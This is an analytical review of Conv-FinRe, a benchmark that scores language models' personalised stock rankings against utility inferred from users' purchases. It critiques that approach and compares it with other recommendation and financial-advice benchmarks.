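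Wang and colleagues standardise each quantity across the ten stocks by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A standardised return of 1 is one standard deviation above the ten stocks' average that week. Standardising puts percentages and squared percentages on a common scale so that they can be added.

The weights λ (lambda) and γ (gamma) represent how much the user dislikes volatility and falls. Each user has one pair of weights, which stays the same for all 23 steps. An invented example with three of the ten stocks shows how they affect the ranking:

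| Stock | Return | Variance | Drawdown | Utility if λ = γ = 0.5 | Utility if λ = γ = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| K | 1.3 | −0.6 | −0.8 | 2.0 | 1.44 |
| L | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.64 |
| M | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0.0 | −0.80 |

L has the highest return but also swings the most. The cautious user, with weights of 0.5, is better off with K, while the bolder user is better off with L. A negative value for variance or drawdown means that the stock was below average on that measure, which adds to its utility.

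### Estimating a person's dislike of risk

Nobody asked the participants for λ and γ. Wang and colleagues estimated them by inverse optimisation, which means working backwards from someone's choices to the goal they seem to pursue. They assumed that users choose by utility plus random noise, according to the multinomial logit model that Besbes and colleagues also used:

P(user buys s) = exp(U_s) / Σ exp(U),

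where the sum covers all the stocks on offer. If only K, L and M were on offer, the cautious user would buy K 67% of the time, L 24% and M 9%. The model thus treats a purchase of L as an ordinary lapse that says something, but not much, about the user's taste for risk.

The estimated weights are those that minimise

−Σ log P(stock bought at step t) + α(λ² + γ²).

The sum is small when the model gives high probabilities to the purchases that the user really made. The term with α, called regularisation, penalises large weights. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero shows what the fit does:

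2αλ = Σ (expected variance − variance of the stock bought).

Here the expected variance is the average variance of the stocks on offer, weighted by the model's choice probabilities. If a user keeps buying stocks with lower variance than this average, the right-hand side is positive and the fit raises λ until the two sides are equal. The condition for γ is the same, with drawdown in place of variance.

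Suppose someone chooses 23 times between two stocks that differ only in variance, standardised to −1 and +1, and picks the lower-variance stock 17 times. The estimate of λ is 0.52 without regularisation and 0.47 with α = 1. The penalty matters more when the choices are more one-sided. If the person picked the lower-variance stock every time, the unpenalised estimate would grow without limit, because a larger λ would always fit slightly better. With α = 1, the estimate would be 1.38.

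The fit uses all of a user's choices, including those that models must later predict in the benchmark. To check the results, financial experts turned each user's λ and γ into a short description of their attitude to risk. Participants then rated how accurately the descriptions captured their reasoning and emotions when choosing stocks, averaging 7.8 on a scale from 0 to 9.

### Four reference rankings

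Conv-FinRe has four references against which to compare a model's ranking:

| Reference | What it puts first | Example for the cautious user |
|---|---|---|
| User choice | The stock the participant bought | L |
| Utility | The stock with the highest U | K, L, M |
| Momentum | The stock with the highest recent cumulative return | L, K, M |
| Risk | The stock with the lowest personal risk penalty, λ · variance + γ · drawdown | M, K, L |

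The user-choice reference identifies only one stock, while the other references rank all ten. The three simulated advisers follow the utility, momentum and risk rankings. Utility is the standardised return minus the risk penalty, so for a user with small weights on risk, it ranks the stocks in nearly the same order as momentum.

### One purchase, two scores

Suppose the cautious user buys L, and a model ranks L first, K second and M third. The hit rate HR@1 is 1, because the model put the purchased stock at the top. To measure how well the ranking serves the user's estimated utility, Wang and colleagues use uNDCG, which is ordinary NDCG with each stock's utility as its worth. With the usual position weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, the model's ranking is worth

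1 · 1 + 2 · 0.63 + 0 · 0.5 = 2.26,

while the best possible order, K, L, M, is worth 2 · 1 + 1 · 0.63 = 2.63. The uNDCG is 2.26/2.63 = 0.86. The best order scores 1.00 but misses the purchase:

| Ranking | HR@1 | Reciprocal rank | uNDCG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| K, L, M (utility order) | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| L, K, M (momentum order) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| M, K, L (risk order) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Average over all orders | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

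A random order does well on uNDCG here, since even a badly placed stock contributes something.

The size of a uNDCG score also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale. Subtracting 1 from each utility in the example gives 1, 0 and −1, which leaves the differences between the stocks unchanged but lowers the score of L, K, M from 0.86 to 0.26. All three terms of U are standardised, so the utilities of the ten stocks add up to zero, and random orders would average exactly 0 under the paper's formula. The paper reports 0.73 for random orders, so Wang and colleagues must have transformed the utilities before scoring, perhaps by adding a constant or by setting negative values to zero. The reported scores are best compared with this random average of 0.73.

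HR@1 and uNDCG don't show why a model put L first. The model might have learned this user's habits, or it might rank stocks by recent return for everybody. Wang and colleagues also compare the model's ranking with each adviser's, using Kendall's τ, the measure of agreement that Parajuli and colleagues used. In the example, the ranking L, K, M has a τ of 0.33 with utility, 1 with momentum and −1 with risk.

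### Results for seven models

Wang and colleagues tested seven language models, the newest from late 2025. The only one specialised in finance is XuanYuan3-70B, a version of Llama 3 trained further on financial text. They limited answers to 126 tokens, which is enough for a ranked list but leaves little room for written reasoning.

| Model | uNDCG | MRR | HR@1 | HR@3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random order | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
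| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

Every model did much better than chance on every measure. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest utility score (uNDCG), 0.97, which is 89% of the way from a random order to a perfect one, while XuanYuan3's 0.92 is 70% of the way. But XuanYuan3 had a higher hit rate than Llama, putting the purchased stock first in about 124 of the 230 cases compared with about 83. A developer choosing between these two models would therefore pick a different one depending on which measure they used.

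Models with the same utility score also differed in how well they predicted purchases. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B all had a utility score of 0.94, but their hit rates ranged from 0.29 to 0.42.

Wang and colleagues interpret Llama's result as the model tending to give idealised advice that balances return and risk. They describe Qwen2.5-72B and XuanYuan3 as better at imitating users' real, often noisy decisions.

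A random order is an easy baseline to beat when predicting purchases, because people have habits. In *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) followed 80 people who traded with virtual money. They asked seven language models, most of them newer than those in Conv-FinRe, to predict whether each person would trade the next day. No model reliably beat the rule that people who traded today will trade tomorrow and the rest will not, which was right 80% of the time. A similar rule for Conv-FinRe would recommend whatever the user bought last. If that rule also scored about 0.5, XuanYuan3 could have achieved its hit rate by copying from the conversation, without understanding the user.

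### Momentum and risk

The comparison with the three advisers separates the models more clearly than uNDCG does:

| Model | τ with utility | τ with momentum | τ with risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
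| XuanYuan3-70B | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

Ten stocks form 45 pairs. A τ of 0.74 means that Llama ordered about 39 of them the same way as the utility ranking, and XuanYuan3's 0.47 means that it did so for about 33.

Every model agreed with momentum almost as much as with utility. Wang and colleagues explain that when markets are trending, stocks with high recent returns also tend to have the highest utilities, so the two rankings overlap. Llama has the highest τ with utility of any model but the second-lowest τ with risk, and they conclude that it struggles to separate protection against losses from the pursuit of growth. A high uNDCG therefore does not establish that a model took the user's dislike of risk into account.

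DeepSeek-V3.2 has the smallest gap between its agreement with utility and its agreement with risk (0.25), and Conv-FinRe calls it the most balanced model. But GPT-5.2 agreed more with all three advisers, including the one concerned with risk, so it has the better record if the aim is to reconcile them.

XuanYuan3 predicted purchases best but had the lowest agreement with every adviser. Wang and colleagues compare the model to an experienced human consultant who puts the client's practical preferences ahead of a formula. The results are also consistent with a model that mostly repeats what the client did before.

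### With and without the conversation history

Wang and colleagues tested whether models learn about a user over time by comparing rankings made with and without the earlier conversation. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained most in utility score during roughly the first ten steps. After that, the gains fluctuated and levelled off for most models. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can roughly infer a user's investment style early on, after which its ranking depends more on the current market than on further knowledge of the user.

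They sort the models into three types by how the history affected their agreement with the utility ranking:

| Type of adviser | Models | Effect of the history | uNDCG on the full task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive advisers | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B | Clear improvement | 0.94, 0.92, 0.94 |
| Transaction-driven analysts | GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B | Little change | 0.94, 0.97 |
| Behavioural overfitters | Qwen2.5-72B, XuanYuan3-70B | Decline | 0.92, 0.92 |

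In the paper's interpretation, the adaptive advisers use the conversation to work out how much risk the user tolerates, the analysts rank stocks well from market data alone but hardly personalise, and the overfitters treat passing whims as lasting preferences. An overfitter might keep stock L at the top of its ranking because a cautious user bought it twice after its price rose, even though most of the user's other purchases were low-volatility stocks.

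The types describe how a model's score changes, not how good its final advice is. DeepSeek-V3.2, an adaptive adviser, ended with the same uNDCG as the two overfitters, and Llama scored highest although it gained little from the history. The history also contains the utility-based adviser's earlier recommendations, so a model could improve by following their pattern without learning anything from the user's purchases. Removing the advisers' messages but keeping the purchases would show whether models learn from the purchases themselves.

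Wang and colleagues argue that benchmarks should measure decision quality separately from agreement with the user's behaviour, because the two are persistently in tension. They say models that rank well by utility often fail to match what users choose, while models that match those choices can overfit short-term noise.

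## What a utility score inferred from choices can and cannot detect

A standard for judging someone's choices is most useful if it doesn't depend on those choices. Wang and colleagues derive theirs from the purchases it is supposed to judge, so Conv-FinRe can detect only some kinds of bad advice. Except where a source is named, what follows is this report's own analysis, based on the formulas and scores in the paper.

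### Occasional lapses and steady mistakes

Suppose two people each choose repeatedly between two stocks with equal returns and drawdowns. The volatile stock has a standardised variance of +1 and the calm one −1, so their utilities differ only by the risk term, and the choice model becomes

P(buys the volatile stock) = 1 / (1 + e^(2λ)).

Ann buys the calm stock 80% of the time and the volatile one when a price jump excites her. Without regularisation, her fitted λ is 0.69, so the utility ranking puts the calm stock first at every step, including the steps where she bought the volatile one.

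Ben buys the volatile stock 80% of the time. He would be better off with the calm stock because he needs the money for a house deposit next year, but he consistently underestimates how much a volatile stock can lose. His fitted λ is −0.69. A negative λ means a taste for volatility, so his "rational" ranking puts the volatile stock first.

| Adviser's first choice | Ann: purchases matched | Ann: agrees with utility | Ben: purchases matched | Ben: agrees with utility |
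|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always the calm stock | 80% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Whatever the person is about to buy | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Always the volatile stock | 20% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The benchmark can detect an adviser that copies Ann's lapses, because that adviser matches more of her purchases but gets a lower utility score. It fails for Ben, because the adviser that would help him most comes last on both purchase matches and utility score, and the one that caters to his mistake gets a perfect utility score.

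Regularisation shrinks Ben's estimate without changing its sign. If he made 20 choices and bought the volatile stock 16 times, α = 1 would give a λ of −0.60. The paper states no constraint on the sign of λ or γ. Requiring both to be non-negative would set Ben's λ to 0 and tie the two stocks, which is better than favouring the volatile one but still gives the good adviser no credit. It would also be wrong for somebody who knowingly enjoys a gamble with money they can afford to lose.

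Observing more purchases would not separate Ben's preferences from his mistakes. Suppose his considered dislike of variance is λ, and his misjudgement adds a steady pull of b towards variance. His choices then depend only on λ − b, so a true λ of 0.5 with a pull of 1.19 produces exactly the same purchases as a λ of −0.69 with no mistake.

### What 23 purchases reveal

Even if people made no consistent mistakes, 23 choices per person would give only a rough estimate of the two weights, λ and γ. The standard error of λ would be about 0.2 at best, so an estimate of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7. Variance and drawdown also tend to rise together, which makes it harder to estimate λ and γ separately.

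Researchers can measure this error by inventing investors with known preferences, simulating their choices and checking whether the fit recovers those preferences. *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) tests its own estimator this way and reports that it accurately recovers investors' sensitivity to transaction costs. Wang and colleagues report no such test. Including some invented investors like Ben would make the test more informative.

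The choice model also assumes a fixed level of randomness in people's choices. Suppose someone has a true λ of 0.5 but chooses four times as consistently as the model assumes. When offered the two stocks above, this person buys the calm one 98% of the time, and the fit gives a λ of 2. They would accept the volatile stock for an extra standardised return of 1, but their inferred utility implies that they would need an extra 4. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found a related problem in simulations, where methods that assumed noisy choices inferred goals poorly when the simulated person was not noisy.

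Finally, the formula rates each stock separately, without accounting for what the person already owns. An investor with most of their money in Verizon may buy Amazon shares to spread the risk. Fitting the formula to that purchase would lower the estimate of how much they mind volatility.

### Utility and recent price rises

The utility ranking is nearly the same as a ranking by recent return (momentum) when λ and γ are small, and regularisation pulls both weights towards 0. If the data are normally distributed, returns are unrelated to risk, and variance and drawdown correlate at 0.5, the expected Kendall's τ between utility and recent return is 0.89 when both weights are 0.1 and 0.55 when both are 0.5. In practice the rankings probably agree more closely than this, because a stock that rose all week has had little drawdown.

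The published scores imply that the utility and momentum rankings conflict on at most 26.5% of stock pairs, so their τ with each other is at least 0.47. Llama-3.3-70B ordered 13% of pairs differently from the utility ranking and 13.5% differently from the momentum ranking. Whenever the two rankings order a pair differently, Llama's order must differ from one of them, so they can't conflict on more pairs than the sum of those percentages.

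No model's agreement with utility differs from its agreement with momentum by more than 0.03. There are two possible reasons:

- The rankings may rarely conflict, in which case a careful analyst and a trend-chaser would get nearly the same scores.
- They may conflict fairly often, with the models siding with each about equally. If they conflicted on 15% of pairs, a gap of 0.03 would mean that a model sided with utility on only 55% of those pairs.

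The results do not show in either case that a model weighed risk against return as the user would. A better test would score models only on the pairs that the two rankings order differently. Reporting the uNDCG of the momentum ranking would also help. If it were close to Llama's 0.97, a model could reach the top of the table by sorting stocks by last week's gains.

Conv-FinRe's motivating case is a cautious saver who buys Tesla after a three-day rise. The rise increases Tesla's recent return, which the formula counts as a benefit to every user. The benchmark would lower Tesla's score only if the penalties for variance and drawdown outweighed that benefit.

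### What a random ranking should score

The reported random score of 0.73, where the printed formula would give 0, suggests that Wang and colleagues rescaled the utilities without stating the rule. For ten stocks with bell-curve utilities, two simple rules come close:

| Treatment of utilities | Approximate average for random orders |
|---|---:|
| As printed | 0 |
| Set negative utilities to zero | 0.62 |
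| Subtract the lowest utility, so the worst stock counts as zero | 0.82 |

Real utilities are unlikely to follow a bell curve exactly, so 0.73 does not show which of these rules the paper used, if it used either. The choice matters because setting negative utilities to zero gives all below-average stocks the same value. A model could then rank the worst stock sixth instead of tenth without lowering its score, even though keeping clients out of terrible investments is an important part of an adviser's job. Subtracting the lowest utility instead would preserve the penalty for that error.

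### A week of prices and a long-term goal

Wang and colleagues want to know whether advice serves a user's long-term goals, but they compute utility from the seven days before each decision. This prevents a reckless purchase from scoring well just because it later made money. But a stock's long-run return can hardly be estimated from a week of data. If a stock returns 10% a year on average, with an annual volatility of 30%, its average daily return is about 0.04%, while the typical error in a seven-day average is about 0.7%, some 18 times as large.

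Volatility is easier to measure, and seven days of data are usually enough to estimate it to within about 30%. The formula therefore has a fixed weight of 1 on its least reliable component, while the weight on volatility varies between users.

The formula doesn't include the user's goals either. The opening interview covers them, but λ and γ are inferred only from purchases. Two people who bought the same shares would get the same utility ranking even if one needed the money in six months and the other was saving for retirement in 30 years.

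### Adviser messages and participants' endorsement

It is unclear whether the models were given the utility ranking they were supposed to infer. In the paper's task description, the model receives the three advisers' recommendations at each decision step, but the formal definition of the input lists only earlier dialogue, the opening interview and current market data. If the input included the current recommendations, a model could score well by copying the right adviser. The highest τ with utility was 0.74, so no model did this consistently, but partial copying could have raised every score.

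The main evidence that λ and γ describe real people is that participants gave the summaries of their attitudes to risk an average rating of 7.8 out of 9. But nobody rated a summary written for someone else, and people tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate (the Barnum effect). A simple control would show each participant two unlabelled summaries, their own and another user's, and ask which fits better. If nine or more of the ten chose their own, guessing would be an unlikely explanation, since it would produce that result only about 1% of the time.

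Even a convincing result would show only that the summaries describe how people choose, because participants rated how well the summary reflected their reasoning and emotions when selecting stocks. A participant could give 9 out of 9 to "You are drawn to stocks with big price swings" and still wish they weren't drawn to such stocks.

### A trade-off that depends on two models

The tension that Wang and colleagues report between utility and purchases is a correlation of −0.53 between uNDCG and HR@1 across seven models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.92 to +0.37, so the data are also compatible with no trade-off.

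The negative correlation between hit rate and uNDCG comes almost entirely from Qwen2.5-72B and XuanYuan3-70B, which have the highest hit rates and tie for the lowest uNDCG. Without these two models, the correlation is −0.02. The paper's contrast between general-purpose and specialised models has even less support, because XuanYuan3-70B is the only specialised model.

Measuring how much uNDCG and hit rate conflict would not require a language model. The utility ranking has a uNDCG of 1 by definition, and its hit rate is how often users bought the stock that the formula ranks first. If that rate were 0.9, a model could do well on both measures, but at 0.2 no model could do very well on both.

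### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from errors

Ben's case is an example of a general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by two hidden parts. The reward function R gives the value of each action to the person in each situation. The planner p turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

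They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, even if the observer can already predict every action. Applied to Ben, three extreme explanations fit equally well:

| What Ben wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since all outcomes are equal to him | He follows a fixed habit |
| To do exactly what he does | He picks what he wants most |
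| To avoid doing exactly what he does | He picks what he wants least |

Some ambiguity about preferences is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the order of preference unchanged. An observer can resolve other ambiguity by watching a rational person in enough different situations. But when the person's rationality is also unknown, the ambiguity is neither harmless nor resolvable in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever an adviser does in this case, some possible reward function makes its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable result) at least half of the largest regret possible.

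When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. Reversing both parts of an explanation, so that a person wants the opposite and pursues it backwards, takes very little extra code. The three extreme explanations also need only short programs, because a program can build them directly from the behaviour.

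Their further claim, that any explanation people would find reasonable is longer than these, is a conjecture. They support it by pointing to the detail such an explanation needs, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But human behaviour is complicated too, so a complicated account of someone's wants and biases could still be the shortest way to produce that behaviour. A similar argument would count against using simplicity in physics, where one could "explain" the history of the universe by putting all of it into the initial conditions. The reversal argument is stronger. A strict rule of choosing the shortest explanation might still prefer the original to its reversed version, but such small differences in length depend on the programming language.

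Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply. Conv-FinRe makes at least two. The first is that a higher recent return is always good for the user, which rules out a complete reversal of Ben's preferences. The second is that departures from utility are random. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that repeated poor choices mislead methods based on the second assumption, as happens with Ben.

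*Human irrationality* (2021) altered the decision rules of simulated people and found that treating a systematic bias as random noise can be worse than making no inference at all. It also found that a biased person's choices can reveal more than a perfectly rational person's, provided the model of the bias is correct. A buyer who never made errors would pick the calm stock every time, whether λ was 0.1 or 2, so the choices would reveal only the sign of λ. A buyer who errs in a known way picks it 55% of the time when λ is 0.1 and 98% of the time when λ is 2, so the choices also reveal its size.

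Researchers can also learn the bias from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, methods that learned how a simulated person planned generally inferred rewards better than methods that assumed perfect or noisily rational planning. Learning the bias still requires an initial assumption. In work that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the assumption is either that people are close to noisily rational or that researchers have examples from which to learn directly how people plan.

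### Data that could separate them

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, argues that learning what people want is not impossible. In his optimistic scenario, researchers label a few examples of biases and preferences, and an algorithm uses these to interpret the large body of writing about both. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labels to help. He argues that anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on a judgement, is formally very close to a preference about taste. If the pessimistic scenario holds, an algorithm could classify the labelled cases correctly and still fail on new ones, however intelligent it was.

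In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, because biases often affect the two differently while the underlying preference should be the same. Suppose Conv-FinRe's researchers asked Ben a month after each decision which stock he would rather have bought, and he chose the calm one 70% of the time. Fitting the same choice model to these answers gives a λ of +0.42, compared with −0.69 from his purchases. If the answers reflect his real preference, his purchases are biased towards volatility by a constant 1.12, and the adviser who always recommended the calm stock was right.

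This conclusion depends on trusting the later answers. If the volatile stock had just crashed, Ben might be overreacting to the loss. Asking him a day later, but before he knows the outcome, would remove the effect of luck and keep some of the benefit of reflection. The researchers could also vary the conditions of the choice, for example by hiding the latest price chart from half the participants. If people bought far fewer volatile stocks without the chart, this would show that the chart influences them, but not whether it informs or misleads them.

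Participants could also mark a purchase as a gamble they don't want future advice to imitate. Shirali's "not interested" button has a similar purpose. Marking would help with lapses people recognise at the time, like Ann's. Ben doesn't know he is making a mistake, so he wouldn't mark his purchases.

The easiest check would be to compare each person's λ with the questionnaire answers about risk that Wang and colleagues already have. If someone described themselves as cautious but had a negative λ, either the answer or the purchases would be a poor guide to what they want. The researchers could ask that person about the difference before using the estimate to score advice.

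## Benchmarks that define utility in other ways

Other recent studies score recommendations against what people later bought, against requirements that can be checked in a catalogue, or against an optimum calculated from a model of someone's life, rather than fitting a formula to each user's choices.

### Recovering what shoppers bought

*RecoAtlas* (Aouali, Vasile and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to Wang and colleagues. It treats purchases and ratings of at least four stars as the ground truth, and a language model's evaluation of the recommendations as a doubtful proxy, because a list can look sensible and still contain products that people rarely buy. It calls search tools trained on these purchases and ratings "utility-aligned", although Conv-FinRe treats the same kind of evidence as noisy.

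In a typical case, somebody wants to take up the guitar, and an agent has to find a guitar, a tuner, a strap and so on in a catalogue of about 63,000 products. To build each case, the researchers took three to seven products that one person had rated highly on Amazon, or bought from the clothing retailer H&M, within seven days. GPT-5.6 checked that the products served a common purpose and wrote a matching request. The agent proposes the same number of products, K, and its score is

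SetHit@K = (products on both lists) / K.

An agent that finds one of five products scores 0.2. A different tuner that would have done just as well earns nothing.

The main comparison used Qwen3.8-27B with two sets of search tools on 1,960 requests for musical equipment. One set matched products to text by meaning, and the other was also trained on other shoppers' behaviour.

| Search tools | Products recovered | AI judge's relevance score (0 to 1) |
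|---|---:|---:|
| Matching by meaning | 8.05% | 0.872 |
| Trained on behaviour | 11.61% | 0.864 |

The agent's recovery of products on the reference lists rose by more than 40%, but the difference in the judge's scores could be due to chance. The judge's input included the request and the product descriptions, but not the agent's explanations. The judge rated most of the recommended products suitable even though the agent missed nearly nine in ten of the products on those lists, so a low recovery rate does not mean the recommendations were bad.

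The behaviour-trained tools may have learned which of many suitable tuners guitarists prefer, which ones Amazon displays most prominently, or both. Aouali and colleagues acknowledge that records of products bought together reflect exposure and popularity as well as real compatibility. Neither of their measures can separate compatibility from the other two.

They also trained two versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. The reward was SetHit@K itself for one version and, for the other, a score from a model trained to tell real sets from altered or mismatched ones.

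| Training | Recovery on H&M | Recovery on instruments |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.11% | 6.07% |
| On H&M, direct reward | 1.30% | 7.01% |
| On H&M, learned reward | 1.95% | 7.33% |
| On instruments, direct reward | 1.95% | 10.40% |
| On instruments, learned reward | 1.94% | 9.00% |

The learned reward did better on H&M and worse on instruments. Aouali and colleagues suggest it helps most when exact matches are rare. For sets of four products, a recovery rate of 1.11% means at most 4.4% of reports contain any correct product. Training compared four reports per request, so all four would initially score zero for at least 82% of requests, giving the model nothing to learn from.

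The transfer results support this explanation. A model trained with the direct reward on instruments, where matches are more common, recovered as much on H&M as the best model trained on H&M. The direct reward therefore encouraged the right behaviour, but it was hard to learn from on H&M. Where matches were common enough, the harm from the learned reward's errors outweighed the benefit of its extra feedback. The paper reports only one training run for each combination, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

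### Requirements that a catalogue can confirm

*τ-Rec* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) scores recommendations with a program instead of purchases or AI judges. The simulated user wants a film that meets definite conditions, such as a running time of at most 120 minutes, and the program checks the recommended film against the catalogue. The program also checks the agent's conduct, such as whether the agent recommended something the user had already seen. In five of the 60 tasks, no film qualifies, and the agent should say so.

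An agent might pass a task once by luck, so each task runs several times. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the measure pass^k is the average over tasks of

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. It estimates the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. Suppose one agent always solves half the tasks and never the other half, while another solves every task in two trials out of four. Both have a pass^1 of 0.5. But the consistent agent's pass^4 is also 0.5, and the erratic one's is 0.

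DeepSeek V4 Flash at its maximum reasoning setting had the highest pass^1 (0.571), but its pass^4 was only 0.350. At a lower setting, the same model had a slightly lower pass^1 (0.560) but the best pass^4 (0.383). The difference in pass^4 is small, because it amounts to 23 of the 60 tasks solved every time compared with 21. The drop from pass^1 to pass^4 matters more, because a user normally asks once and can't tell a lucky answer from a dependable one.

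Agents did much worse when the user held back some requirements, but those tasks also differed in other ways. A successor, *τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, November 2026), removes this problem by giving each of 150 book requests in three versions that differ only in when the user reveals the requirements. It tests four language models, each with two search interfaces, and two scripted agents that use no language model. The table covers only requests that some book in the catalogue satisfies.

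| When the user reveals the requirements | Language models, pass^1 | Language models, pass^4 | Script that proposes popular books | Script that learns from rejections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All at the start | 0.975 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| One at the start, the rest if asked | 0.756 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Some never | 0.283 | 0.099 | 0.622 | 0.956 |

Most failures in the middle row occurred because models did not ask for missing information. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, solved nearly every task when given all the information, but otherwise it often asked no questions. Its success rate rose by 59 percentage points when it was instructed to ask first, and every model reached a success rate of at least 0.931 with that instruction.

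If the user never states a requirement, the agent has to propose books and learn from the rejections. In one trial, a user asked for science fiction published by 2001 and also wanted it to be for young adults, but didn't say so. The agent ran 93 searches and proposed *I, Robot*, which the user rejected. It then recommended *Fahrenheit 451* without checking whether the user would accept it. In 78% of failures of this type, the agent recommended a book that it had never proposed. When told to propose first, the models did only as well as the script that works through popular books. Explaining to the models what a rejection means helped further, but they still did worse than the script that uses rejections to rule out possible requirements.

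The simulated user follows fixed rules that nobody has validated against people. Real users are usually more forthcoming. In an analysis of 11,348 human conversations about films, people volunteered 36% of their first requirements, gave 52% in answer to a question, and revealed 12% only after a suggestion. The benchmark also leaves out taste, so two books that meet the same conditions score the same even if the reader would love one and abandon the other.

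### Advice compared with a calculated optimum

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, compare a chatbot's advice with what people currently do and with what an economic model calculates they should do. In the model, a person works from age 22 to 65, may lose their job, earns uncertain returns on savings and dies by 90. The optimum is the plan for spending and investing that maximises the expected value of

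Σ βᵗ · Cₜ^(1−γ) / (1−γ).

Here Cₜ is spending in year t, β is patience (the weight on next year relative to this year), and γ is how much the person dislikes risk. An extra dollar adds less utility when spending is already high, so the optimal plan has no big swings in spending.

The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 lives. In each year of a simulated life, the program picked a request written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, updated the figures in it, and sent it to GPT-5.2. Another model turned the reply into dollar amounts. The program then drew that year's pay and investment returns.

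Compared with what the respondents were doing, the advice was a clear improvement by the general principles of the theory. A third of them owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. In the simulation, almost everybody who followed the advice invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds, and had over $10,000 by the age of 30. The advice differed from the optimum in more specific ways:

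| Situation | Following the advice | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a job | Spending falls by about half, like income | Spending barely falls |
| Retirement | Over 98% of withdrawals are at or below 4% of savings | Almost nobody withdraws less than 4% |
| Share prices rise | Shares become a larger part of the portfolio | The person rebalances |
| Choosing a saving rate | 31% of rates are multiples of 10% | Rates vary smoothly |

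Choukhmane and colleagues summarised the advice by finding the values of β and γ whose optimum comes closest to it. The best fit for β was 1.034. Someone with that β would value utility 30 years from now 2.7 times (1.034³⁰) as much as utility today, whereas people normally prefer to have things sooner. The value for GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model, was almost the same (1.032). When the researchers wrote a more detailed prompt, GPT-5.2's β fell to 0.99 and spending became smoother, but the advice still didn't rebalance portfolios.

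Some of these gaps may not be mistakes. The model leaves out any wish to leave money to children, although few respondents mentioned one. Choukhmane and colleagues also suggest that the chatbot may set high targets because people tend to save less than an adviser recommends. If someone saves only two thirds of what they are advised to, advice to save 15% leads them to save 10%. The simulation assumes that people follow the advice exactly, so it would count the higher target as an error.

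### When to recommend nothing

Conv-FinRe asks models to rank ten stocks, so it cannot reward advice to buy none of them. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, study when a recommender for leisure trips should stay silent. They define net utility as the enjoyment of an activity minus the time and money spent getting there, and propose two rules:

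- Under the probability rule, the system recommends a trip only if the chance that its net utility is at least zero exceeds a threshold.
- Under the regret rule, it recommends a trip only if the expected shortfall from the best available option is small enough.

Suppose a restaurant across town offers 3 units of enjoyment, minus 2 for travel, and a nearby café offers 2, minus 0.5 for travel. The restaurant's net utility is 1 and the café's is 1.5. If the estimate for the restaurant has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that its net utility is at least zero is 84%, so the restaurant passes a threshold of 60%. It fails the regret rule if the tolerance is below 0.5, the difference between the two net utilities. A system with much less information about the user, and a standard deviation of 5, would put the chance at 58% and recommend nothing.

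Uğurel and Yabe tested the rules on 250 simulated travellers over 60 days:

| Policy | Average net utility | Trips with negative utility | Travellers worse off than without a recommender |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Probability rule (60%) | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
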